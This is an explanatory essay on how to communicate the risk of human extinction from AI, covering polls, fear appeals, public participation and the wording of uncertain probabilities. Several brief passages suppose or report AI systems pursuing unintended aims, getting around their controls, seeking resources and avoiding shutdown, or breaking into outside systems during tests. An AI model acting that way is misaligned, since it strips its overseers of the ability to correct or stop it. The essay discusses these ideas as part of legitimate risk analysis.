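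If the public is angry about suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, lawmakers might respond by requiring companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. Officials could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. Proponents of this view concede that none of this is guaranteed. Lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without reducing the risk of extinction.

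Public opinion has moved since November 2025, when they saw no strong evidence that concern about extinction was growing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30 after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, found 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The rise is uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives.

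These figures are strong evidence against the claim that most people cannot grasp the idea. But telling a pollster about a worry falls far short of writing to a senator, and people still worry a great deal about more familiar dangers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans worried AI may take jobs and were more willing to slow its development than to stop it.

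### The charge of hidden motives

A parent who reads a leaflet about a teenager's suicide will assume that the people who wrote it are mainly worried about teenagers. If those people are mainly worried about extinction and picked the story because it moves readers, the parent doesn't know something that matters in deciding how much to trust them. A parent who finds out later may feel used and doubt the next warning too.

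In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe accuse people of lying if they privately want AI development to stop but publicly praise something weaker. They count it as lying to hide one's beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to believe something false. In the most prominent reply, a commenter objects to the word "lying" and argues that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to succeed. The comparison holds as long as the campaigner admits to wanting $20. Likewise, people can honestly campaign for chatbot rules if they say openly that they also fear something worse.

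The choice of story can also mislead people about risk. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid cases partly because of the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They discuss Adam Raine, whose suicide led to a lawsuit and many news stories about chatbots. They say the case leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but still consider such stories useful for making AI a political issue, however rare the events are.

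In McQueen's example of where this can lead, violent crime in the United States fell during the 1990s, but network news stories about murder increased by an estimated 600 percent between 1990 and 1998, and most Americans never noticed that they were becoming safer. Such coverage can mislead people even if every story is true. A leaflet about a chatbot suicide can do the same unless its writers add how many cases are known, or say that nobody has a good count.

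The best reply to the charge of hidden motives is that present harms are real and need rules anyway. Children who use chatbots need protection whether or not AI ever threatens humanity, and many people who campaign for them have no other motive. A parent who supports independent audits of chatbots for a child's sake gets what the leaflet's writers promised, even if they also hope the auditors will one day find a more serious danger.

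This reply covers only measures that the stated harm would justify on its own. A limit on the computing power that companies may use for training, for example, would do little for a lonely teenager. Campaigners who use a suicide to win support for such a limit need to explain their other reason for wanting it. The strategy of Trippenbach and colleagues allows this, since they already ask campaigners to present each harm as a sign that AI needs broader rules. Adding a sentence about extinction would make the connection honest, though it might also lose some support if the researchers are right about how people react.

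### Fear that leaves room for debate

Both kinds of message rely on fear, whether of extinction or of losing a job or a child. McQueen defends fear appeals, messages that describe a threat vividly to make people act against it. She writes about climate change, which has to compete with other problems because people can only worry about so much. Americans' concern about the environment fell after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again after the financial crisis of 2008. Fear can draw attention back to a distant danger. A well-made appeal shows people that something severe threatens them or those they care about, then recommends an effective response they can carry out.

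Critics call frightening messages fearmongering. McQueen answers that fearmongers lead people to overestimate a danger, while most people underestimate the danger of climate change, so a frightening message can bring their beliefs closer to the evidence. Her answer is weaker for AI, because experts disagree too much to say whether the public overestimates or underestimates the danger.

McQueen also addresses the objection that fear ends debate. During the Cold War, Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies told Americans to choose between hunting down communists and national destruction. A speaker can avoid forcing such a choice by describing one threat and several possible responses, then letting the public debate them. This is harder for MIRI, which believes that only a worldwide halt will prevent disaster. It can say so and still describe the alternatives fairly, explaining why it thinks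 they would fail. It already asks for one less drastic step, an "off-switch" that would let governments stop development later if they chose to.

McQueen worries most about resignation, because terrified people may decide that nothing can be done. She doesn't think campaigners should switch to cheerful messages, which can leave people waiting for new technology or for their leaders to solve the problem. She draws on Aristotle, who advised rulers to make distant dangers feel near. He also observed that fear makes people deliberate, but that nobody deliberates about hopeless things. A frightening message therefore has to include a realistic reason for hope.

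Campaigners may also have to ask people to do something difficult. Health campaigners usually recommend something easy, but steps like buying solar panels and reusable bottles will not stop climate change. McQueen wants campaigners to say that the work is political and difficult, and to appeal to people's courage.

She leaves open what to do if exaggeration worked better than accuracy, as the economist Thomas Schelling had suggested it might for climate change. A campaigner who exaggerated would lose the defense against the charge of fearmongering, because that defense depends on the fear being in proportion to the threat.

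### Urgency, salience and a path to action

People who think messages should only inform can accept much of this. Even a balanced account is of little use if it arrives too late, or if readers miss the important part or can't act on it.

Conveying urgency means telling readers how soon somebody has to decide and what becomes harder with delay. The writer should give the reasons for the deadline, since salespeople also often claim that time is running out.

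Writers make the gravest danger salient by putting it where a hurried reader will see it and explaining what it has to do with that reader's life. A concrete case can help, as long as the writer also says how common such cases are.

Communicators can easily leave out what their audience can do. A parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through one briefing to ask what to do about the problem, adding that a person could go home very aware of it and still not know. García Martínez now raises next steps much earlier. Lawmakers can question ministers or propose amendments, while most voters can do little more than write to their lawmakers. Readers also need efficacy information, which covers both what an action is and how well it works. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these directly won over between five and ten parliamentarians.

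## The view that experts and companies should not define the risk alone

An AI company might announce that its new model has a one in ten thousand chance of helping somebody start an epidemic, and that this is an acceptable risk. Even if the figure is right, the company has made several choices for other people. It has counted deaths from disease and left out lost jobs. It has weighed a danger to everyone against benefits that will go mainly to its customers and shareholders. It has also decided how low a risk must be to be acceptable.

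Some people consider such a message inadequate even if its facts are accurate, because technical knowledge cannot settle these choices. *Risk Perception and Its Impacts on Risk Governance* (Renn and Klinke, 2016) concludes that decisions about acceptable risk have to combine evidence with moral standards and attitudes toward uncertainty. *Bringing values and deliberation to science communication* (Dietz, 2013) holds that a good decision must deal competently with both facts and values, and that people's values differ greatly. The objection applies to alarming messages too. A campaigner who writes that even a small chance of extinction matters more than all the harm AI does today has made a moral judgment that many readers may reject.

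Schroeder wanted scientists to present their results according to the audience's values. Supporters of public participation go further and want the people who would bear the risk to speak for themselves. Critics of extinction warnings add that a small group of researchers and company heads has already decided what "AI risk" means. Some people hold both views, but a person can want more participation and still fear extinction.

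### Facts, institutions and values

Renn and Levine, in *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, sort disputes about risk into three levels, adapting a scheme by Rayner and Cantor. In the examples below, a hypothetical company wants to train a much more powerful AI model.

| Level | What people disagree about | Example | What earns trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How likely the harm is, and how large | How often do current models disobey instructions in tests? | Data and findings from independent scientists |
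| Institutions | Who bears the risk, who benefits, and whether the managers are competent | Would the company stop if the tests went badly? | A record of good management and openness to public demands |
| Values | What kind of society people want | Should anyone build machines that could take over most human decisions? | A basic agreement on the values at stake |

Conflict intensifies as a dispute moves from facts to institutions and then to values. Scientists and agencies are most comfortable with facts, but Renn and Levine observe that purely technical disputes are rare. They warn that little frustrates people more than coming to discuss values and getting a detailed technical analysis. For example, a chart of AI models' test scores would do little to answer parents who ask whether their children will have any say in a world run by machines.

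More data cannot settle a dispute about values. Suppose two sisters both accept that a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. One has an incurable illness and hopes the model will help find a treatment. The other thinks no company may take such a chance with her children's lives. If researchers refine the estimate to 0.8 percent, neither has much reason to change her mind. Facts still matter, since an estimate of one in a billion might lead them to agree. But someone has to decide how low a risk is acceptable, and researchers cannot determine that by testing the model.

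Renn and Levine cite Sweden's referendum on nuclear power as an example of how to settle such a dispute. Swedes had argued about nuclear power as heatedly as other Europeans. The vote produced agreement on how far it could grow and what counted as legitimate use of it. They say people could then discuss technical and organizational solutions without reopening the argument about how to live. They caution that each such debate is too particular to yield general lessons. A national vote would also settle less for AI, since a country that limits AI at home still faces the dangers of systems built abroad.

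A factual dispute can become a dispute about whether institutions deserve trust. Renn and Levine point out that members of the public have no laboratory and cannot afford to hire a scientist to check competing claims. People are in the same position with AI, because outsiders can rarely examine a company's most capable models before release. They have to judge whether the company deserves their trust, and independent checks on it may help them more than additional published results.

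Inviting the public to meetings does not guarantee trust either. In the surveys that Renn and Levine reviewed, how open people thought an institution was had hardly any connection with how many opportunities it gave them to take part. It depended more on whether they could see how the institution made decisions and whether outsiders could hold it in check.

Renn and Schweizer (2008), in *Inclusive Risk Governance*, base their approach on the belief that decisions should involve everyone who can contribute relevant knowledge and values. A slide presentation, *Governing and communicating risks in a post truth era*, suggests that experts deal with complexity, affected groups help decide what to do under uncertainty, and the wider public discuss ambiguity, which arises when people interpret the same risk differently.

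### What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) applies this thinking to the study of threats to humanity. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were criticizing their own field. When they released a first version in 2021, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

They begin with the definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to extinguish Earth-originating intelligent life early or to destroy, permanently and drastically, its potential for desirable development. Everything then depends on what is desirable. Cremer and Kemp say that the most influential work in the field answers with a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

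- **Transhumanism:** people should explore ways of becoming something more than human.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome has the largest total of well-being, so adding more happy lives makes the world better.
- **Strong longtermism:** in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever will have the best effects on the far future.

Bostrom also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches full technological development. Under this definition, a world in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Total utilitarians are only a small part of that group.

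The philosopher Toby Ord used a more neutral definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He suggested that humanity first make itself safe and then take time to reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify all the threats to that potential before deciding what it is. The definition has also confused the public. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

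Calculations can also hide assumptions about value. Researchers often multiply the value of an outcome by its probability to get an expected value. Given a 1 percent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of losing that future is worth 10⁴⁰ expected lives. That is far more than the population of the Earth, so almost any present sacrifice would seem justified. Cremer and Kemp object that the result looks scientific even though the probabilities are guesses and the calculation assumes a contested moral theory.

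They also fault researchers for listing hazards, such as engineered viruses and AI, and asking whether each could kill everyone. Disaster researchers also look at who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and how people respond. By that method, an AI system that can attack power grids is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals have no backup generators, and the country can reduce the risk without changing the AI.

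They complained that the field rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies, because its leading writers thought this impossible or undesirable. That complaint is now dated, since MIRI and ControlAI campaign to stop the most advanced AI.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how likely extinction is from the questions of why it would be bad and what a good society looks like. They also want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions and borrow better methods from climate science and disaster research. In their view, the field should recruit people with different values, and ordinary citizens should deliberate on its policy recommendations before governments adopt them.

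Cremer and Kemp accept that most people, whatever their moral outlook, want to avoid extinction. The warning "AI could kill everyone" therefore depends on a factual claim but on hardly any contested values. "AI could cause an existential catastrophe" may also depend on a whole philosophy that is left unstated. Someone writing for the public who is worried about a future in which people survive but machines make the important decisions should describe that future and let readers judge how bad it would be.

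### Truth, sincerity and rightness

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished speakers who want to reach an understanding with their listeners from those who merely want to get something from them. A speaker of the first sort claims that a statement is true, that it is sincere, and that it can be justified by norms the listeners accept. Listeners may challenge any of these claims. Some critics have used the three claims to test the argument that AI will surpass human intelligence and could then destroy humanity, and they conclude that it fails on all three.

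On truth, they argue that human intelligence comes from having a body and living among other people, so a machine cannot acquire it through computation alone. This may be a good argument about consciousness, but an AI system does not need consciousness to do harm. A program that can plan and carry out an attack on a water supply is dangerous whether or not it understands what water is. They concede that AI could become an existential danger if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons. They would blame the people, which is fair, but the public would still need a warning.

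On sincerity, they point to company heads who warn about the machines they are building and who may gain investment and political influence from those warnings. They admit that nobody can know for certain what a speaker believes, and that some of these people probably believe what they say. Suspicion about a speaker's motives doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to check the claim with someone who doesn't stand to gain from it.

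On rightness, the critics say that extinction warnings depend on longtermism and on Western ideas that much of the world had no part in choosing. But a warning about the danger to people alive today doesn't depend on longtermism. The objection applies more strongly to the decision to build dangerous systems. If a Californian company accepts a risk to humanity because it expects a competitor to take it otherwise, a farmer in Kenya shares the danger without having had any say. An optimistic message about the cures that AI will bring also fails the test of rightness if it assumes that the farmer has agreed to the risk.

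Critics of extinction warnings also have their own values. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared MIRI's account of the extinction problem with the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies how AI harms marginalized groups. MIRI prioritizes survival, Andreessen prioritizes growth, and DAIR prioritizes justice for people harmed by technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev fault all three camps for describing the future as more fixed than it is. However, MIRI's proposal for an "off-switch" depends on governments still being able to change course. The comparison is also only a sketch because it uses one text for each camp.

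### Are the warnings poorly grounded?

The critics charge that the claims have weak grounds, that they draw attention away from present harms, and that they give authority to insiders. These charges are separate, so a warning might deserve one and not the others.

The most systematic case that the grounds are weak comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases for work on AI and existential risk and found 188 separate papers. They kept the 81 that dealt with the subject properly, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

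Bareis and colleagues found that many authors defined AI by comparing it with people, or assumed, without explaining how, that it would become conscious. Authors also gave dates and probabilities that nobody knows how to calculate. Turchin, for example, gave human-level AI a 5 percent chance of arriving within a few years, and Dung argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make their authors seem more precise and authoritative than a careful description in words would. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. Thorstad was one of the few who did, arguing that rapid improvement would run into economic and physical limits.

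These are real faults, and a public message that repeats an unexplained probability has them too. But Bareis and colleagues also conclude that extinction by AI is closer to a "wishful worry" than to a plausible future that deserves priority from policymakers. Their review cannot support so strong a conclusion. They acknowledge that it leaves out work outside the two databases, and much of the debate has taken place in books and online essays, so some of the best arguments may be missing. Also, even if the arguments they reviewed are weak, the conclusion of those arguments could still be true.

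People can argue well about a harm that has not happened yet. An engineer can condemn a bridge before it falls by measuring its steel and the weight of its traffic. Nobody has a theory of AI as reliable as the theory of bridges, so a writer has to set out each step of the argument and let readers test it. One version of the argument is that AI systems will carry out long tasks without supervision, some will pursue aims nobody intended, those systems will get around the controls on them, and people will be unable to stop them in time. Readers can ask for evidence for each step. More evidence exists now than when Bareis and colleagues ran their search, since Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed in 2026 that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Those incidents support the earlier steps more than the claim that people will be unable to stop such systems in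 time.

### Do they displace present harms?

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) opens with a Buddhist story about a hare that is hit by a falling fruit, decides the world is ending and runs. Other animals join the stampede toward the sea until a lion stops them. The authors, who work mainly in bioethics, do not dismiss the risk of extinction, but they worry that it dominates headlines and draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.

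Their examples include software that reproduces racial bias in policing and sentencing, and a language model that gave different diagnoses depending on a patient's race or gender. People can also be harmed by being left out of the data. By a 2018 estimate, an American household could produce a piece of digital data every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people had no internet access, produced none. Developers who train systems on such data will know little about Mozambicans.

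Jecker and colleagues also ask for consistency. They think it odd to halt AI for the sake of survival while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, which might threaten humanity too. They also want messages to mention what people might lose if AI were halted. For example, researchers have used AI to find two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, that kill some of the most dangerous bacteria.

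There is little evidence that worrying about one AI risk makes people worry less about another. The authors cite a 2023 poll in which most of 1,600 scientists were concerned about immediate problems such as bias and fraud. But the poll was about the use of AI in science, so it is weak evidence of how respondents would rank extinction. Hoes and Gilardi have since found in experiments that reading about extinction did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. Newspapers, research funders and parliaments may still behave differently from individual readers, because a committee with time for only one topic has to choose between, for example, superintelligence and biased sentencing software.

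Some measures, such as independent audits of AI models, serve both concerns, but others compete for resources, as when two research programs apply for the same grant. A writer who says that society should put extinction first should therefore say what would get less money or attention as a result.

### Do they hand authority to insiders?

If the public believes that AI might destroy humanity, governments will probably seek advice from the people who understand AI best, many of whom build it. In 2023 Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI led by a technology investor, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of leading AI companies had signed. Jecker and colleagues object that a narrow group speaks for humanity in this debate. They cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which more than a third of the principles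 came from the United States and Britain and none came from African or South American countries.

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe fear of AI as an unusual moral panic. In an ordinary moral panic, the press and public figures exaggerate the threat from an unpopular group, and officials respond with controls that often outlast the fear. With AI, they argue, company leaders themselves raise the alarm. Saying that a product could end civilization advertises its power and draws attention away from the harm the companies are doing now.

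They also blame the word "AI", which covers chatbots, surveillance cameras and imagined superintelligences. Protesters who treat these as one independent creature end up supporting the companies' own picture of AI. Writers on any side can avoid this by naming who made a decision. If they write "the bank rejected her application using software that it had never tested for bias" instead of "AI rejected her loan application", readers know whom to question.

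The argument from moral panic explains some speakers' motives much better than others'. It does not fit Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic to warn the public, or MIRI, which wants to stop the industry's most ambitious work. Whether a warning strengthens the companies depends largely on what the speaker asks for. The leading firms would gain power if governments let them write safety standards, and would lose some if governments banned superintelligence.

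Critics can also claim too much authority. When Bareis and two colleagues tell policymakers not to prioritize extinction risk, they are judging which risks deserve public attention. They may be right, but citizens should be able to question that judgment too.

### Asking the people at risk

Cremer and Kemp do not expect the public to dismiss catastrophic risks. They cite citizens' assemblies on climate change, in which ordinary people studied and discussed the subject, then recommended changes across many parts of the economy and laws against large-scale environmental destruction. Other experts complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Public participation might therefore lead to stricter rules on AI than many companies and officials want.

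Cremer and Kemp also argue that assemblies would make better decisions, partly because Hong and Page showed mathematically and in computer simulations that a diverse group can outperform a group of individually better problem solvers. This result from a model is weak evidence that an assembly could forecast what AI will do. The stronger reason for holding assemblies is that their members have as much right as any expert to say which risks they are willing to take.

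A government could choose a hundred residents by lot to roughly match the population in age, income and education. They would hear from researchers who expect a catastrophe, researchers who don't, and people whom AI systems have already harmed. After several weekends of discussion, they might say what chance of disaster they would accept in return for new medicines, and which harms every public report on AI should cover. The organizers would have to publish the briefing papers and say who paid for them, because whoever picks the speakers can influence the result. Members drawn from one country could not represent the rest of the world.

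An assembly takes months, and some warnings cannot wait that long. If a company discovers that one of its models is breaking into hospital computers, the hospitals need to know that day. An assembly could agree in advance on what sort of incident requires a public warning, who should issue it and what it must contain, just as residents beside a river are best asked about evacuation before the water rises. It could then review the first real case.

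Assemblies can also be too slow when there is no emergency, because developers may replace a model before an assembly reports on it. Members would do better to consider questions that change slowly, such as who should be allowed to impose a risk on everyone else and what they would owe in return.

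## How to state a risk accurately when nothing like it has happened

We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities against past weather. If it rained on about 70 of the last 100 days given a 70 percent chance of rain, those forecasts were accurate. A warning of human extinction can't be checked this way, because there are no past cases and no one would survive to record one.

Such a warning can still be accurate in a narrower sense. It can faithfully report what someone believes and on what grounds, and include predictions about smaller, nearer events that people can check as they happen. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that researchers without a historical record can still study mechanisms, test components and collect expert judgments, but that they should state their assumptions and say which observations would change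 the forecast.

### What a complete claim contains

"AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity" sounds definite, but a reader can't tell what would count as destruction or when it might come. A complete claim specifies:

- the event, such as the death of nearly everyone or the permanent loss of human control
- the period, such as the next ten years or the next hundred
- the conditions assumed, such as whether governments add new limits on AI
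- whose judgment it is, and whether it comes from a formal model, a survey or one person's reflection
- how widely the judgments of other informed people spread
- the evidence quality
- what would raise or lower the estimate

A researcher might write: "I think there is about a 10 percent chance that AI will kill most people before 2050 if governments add no new limits on the most capable systems. This is my own judgment, and the five colleagues I asked gave answers from 1 to 40 percent. Because nothing like this has happened, my estimate rests on an argument about how AI systems pursue goals. I would halve it if we could reliably identify a model's goals, and raise it if a model in ordinary use blocked an attempt to shut it down."

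Reassuring claims need the same details. An executive who says there is no evidence that a model is dangerous should also say who looked for evidence and how.

When people describe a risk without precedent, they most often leave the event vague. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, mocks the phrase in his title by asking which outcomes are similarly bad, and complains that "AI" is too vague a name for the hazard. If AI helps somebody design a virus that kills everyone, the virus does the killing, and biologists know more than AI researchers about whether such a virus is possible. AI would still be part of the cause if it made the virus easier to design, but his complaint is a good reason to say how AI would lead to disaster, so that readers know which experts to ask.

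Dates need similar care. Davila Montenegro points out that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is a much smaller claim than predicting that, by the same year, somebody will deploy them and they will defeat every safeguard and kill everyone. Someone who warns that AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade is making all of these claims.

### Likelihood and confidence

The UN climate panel has spent more than two decades working out how to word uncertain findings. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, expressed in words with set meanings. "Likely", for example, means at least 66 percent, and "very unlikely" means at most 10 percent. Confidence is a judgment of how sound a finding is, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree.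 It has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", which should not be read as probabilities.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference between a forecast and confidence in it with a weather forecaster who expects sun all day tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can add, "I am 95 percent confident in the forecast." That figure describes how well the forecaster's method works, not the weather. Nobody can calculate such a figure for forecasts of extinction, so a writer has to describe the grounds for confidence in words.

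Under the panel's rules, authors should normally have high confidence before they attach a likelihood to an event. When scientists understand a process poorly, authors rate the evidence and the agreement separately and explain what the outcome depends on. They would probably rate extinction by AI as "limited evidence, low agreement", without stating a likelihood.

The label "limited evidence" is honest, but a newspaper reader could easily take it to mean that there is little to worry about. Mastrandrea and colleagues guard against this by urging authors to describe unlikely outcomes with very large or irreversible effects, in words if they have no numbers. Someone writing about AI for the public can do the same by adding that informed people's estimates range from well under 1 percent to over 90 percent, and by presenting those figures as opinions.

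The panel also forbids authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. The phrase stands for a probability between 33 and 66 percent, which is a substantial claim. Someone who says the chance of an AI catastrophe is "fifty-fifty, who knows" is confusing a probability estimate with not knowing.

*Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) argues that the panel's likelihoods are neither frequencies nor degrees of belief, because the panel calculates them with both frequentist and Bayesian statistics. The paper concludes that they express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method. There are no frequencies to calculate for extinction by AI, so a writer who gives a probability should call it a degree of belief.

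### How readers understand the words

Calibrated language works only if readers know what probability each term stands for. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. They asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read thirteen sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the panel's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

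| Term | Panel's definition | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted every term as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Access to the table of definitions helped only a little. Printing the numbers in the text cut the share of estimates outside the panel's range from 53 to 41 percent, but misunderstanding remained common.

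A later experiment with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries had similar results. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27 percent of readers understood the words as the panel meant them, rising to 40 percent when numbers followed in brackets. Budescu told them that some readers' own opinions probably influenced their answers. An Indian author of the panel's reports saw no need to change the wording, since government delegates had raised no serious objection to it. But most newspaper readers never see the definitions that delegates can learn by working with the reports.

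These errors would distort messages about AI. If a company calls a disaster "very unlikely" and means one chance in a thousand, many readers will think of something closer to one in three. Many will also take a scientist's "very likely" as a weaker warning than the scientist intended. Writers should give the number alongside the word. They should also define the event, because Budescu and colleagues found that volunteers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about vaguely defined "extreme" nights than in one about a four-meter rise in sea level.

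A University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain found that some of the UN climate panel's terms led readers to think that scientists were divided or their predictions implausible (*How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust*, 2025).

### Whether stated uncertainty lowers trust

Many communicators leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the audience. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* suggests that this fear is exaggerated. Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total, on topics such as immigration and global warming. People who saw a numerical range still trusted its source. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words, for example by saying that the true figure could be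 higher or lower.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave 10,519 people in several countries statistics about COVID-19, with or without a numerical range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the statistic, but it did not affect trust in the source. A second study found much the same for estimates of future COVID-19 figures, which partly answers the worry that people tolerate uncertainty about the present but not about the future.

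Extinction by AI is a harder case because an honest range could run from nearly zero to nearly certain, whereas a COVID-19 forecast might run from 400 to 600 deaths. Readers may doubt that experts who give such a wide range are useful, though no experiment has settled how they would react. But whether uncertainty is expressed in words or numbers probably matters here too, so "between 2 and 20 percent, in my judgment" is a safer choice than "we can't really be sure".

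### Personal probabilities of doom

People who work on AI often ask one another for a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The answers often aren't comparable, even when the numbers are close. In 2020 Toby Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten. His figure covered the next hundred years, included futures in which people survive but permanently lose their potential, and allowed for the chance that humanity would take the danger seriously. In 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within thirty years. Hinton's claim is considerably more alarming because the event is narrower and the period shorter.

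Two people can give the same probability of catastrophe for opposite reasons. One may think superintelligence is unlikely but would almost certainly be fatal, and the other that it is nearly certain but probably manageable. Only the second has much reason to support research on controlling it.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the reasoning behind opinions in Lex Fridman podcast interviews. On existential risk, guests differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about what current AI can do, but they disagreed about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. About three-quarters of the extracted opinions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

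Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. Still, the study suggests that journalists would do better to ask speakers which step in the argument they find most doubtful than to ask "What is your p(doom)?" They could then ask someone on the other side about that step.

### What surveys of researchers can support

A survey shows the range of expert opinion, which a single expert's estimate can't. In the best-known survey, from 2023 and now mainly of historical interest, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Davila Montenegro describes the answers as evidence of serious concern and disagreement, and warns against treating them as a measured rate of extinction.

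The wording of the question had a large effect on the answers. Some respondents estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The second outcome is one way for the first to occur, so it cannot be more likely. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

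The effect was even larger for dates. Respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for tasks was 2060.

A writer who quotes the survey should give its year and the wording of its question, and might say that "in 2023 the typical answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording". Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make the respondents good at forecasting social collapse. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

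Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts helps explain the spread. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may be unable to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The least concerned respondents tended to know least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. The sample was small, and the survey came before the events of 2026.

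### The case for numbers and the case against

Vague words let people believe they agree when they don't. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all approved the same sentence. AI experts who sign a statement about "serious risk" could disagree just as widely about the odds.

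Numbers also let other people check a forecaster. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of rapid progress toward superhuman AI because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the scenario's writers conceded that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true. But the detail made it possible to grade the scenario, which nobody could have done with a forecast that AI would "advance rapidly". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, and they later raised this to about 75 percent.

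Bareis and colleagues objected to numbers because they suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A figure of 12.7 percent implies a calculation, and even a round 10 percent can reach a headline without its qualifications, as the climate panel's sea-level figures did. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify a small part of an argument that an AI system is safe. They found this difficult but thought the attempt improved the argument.

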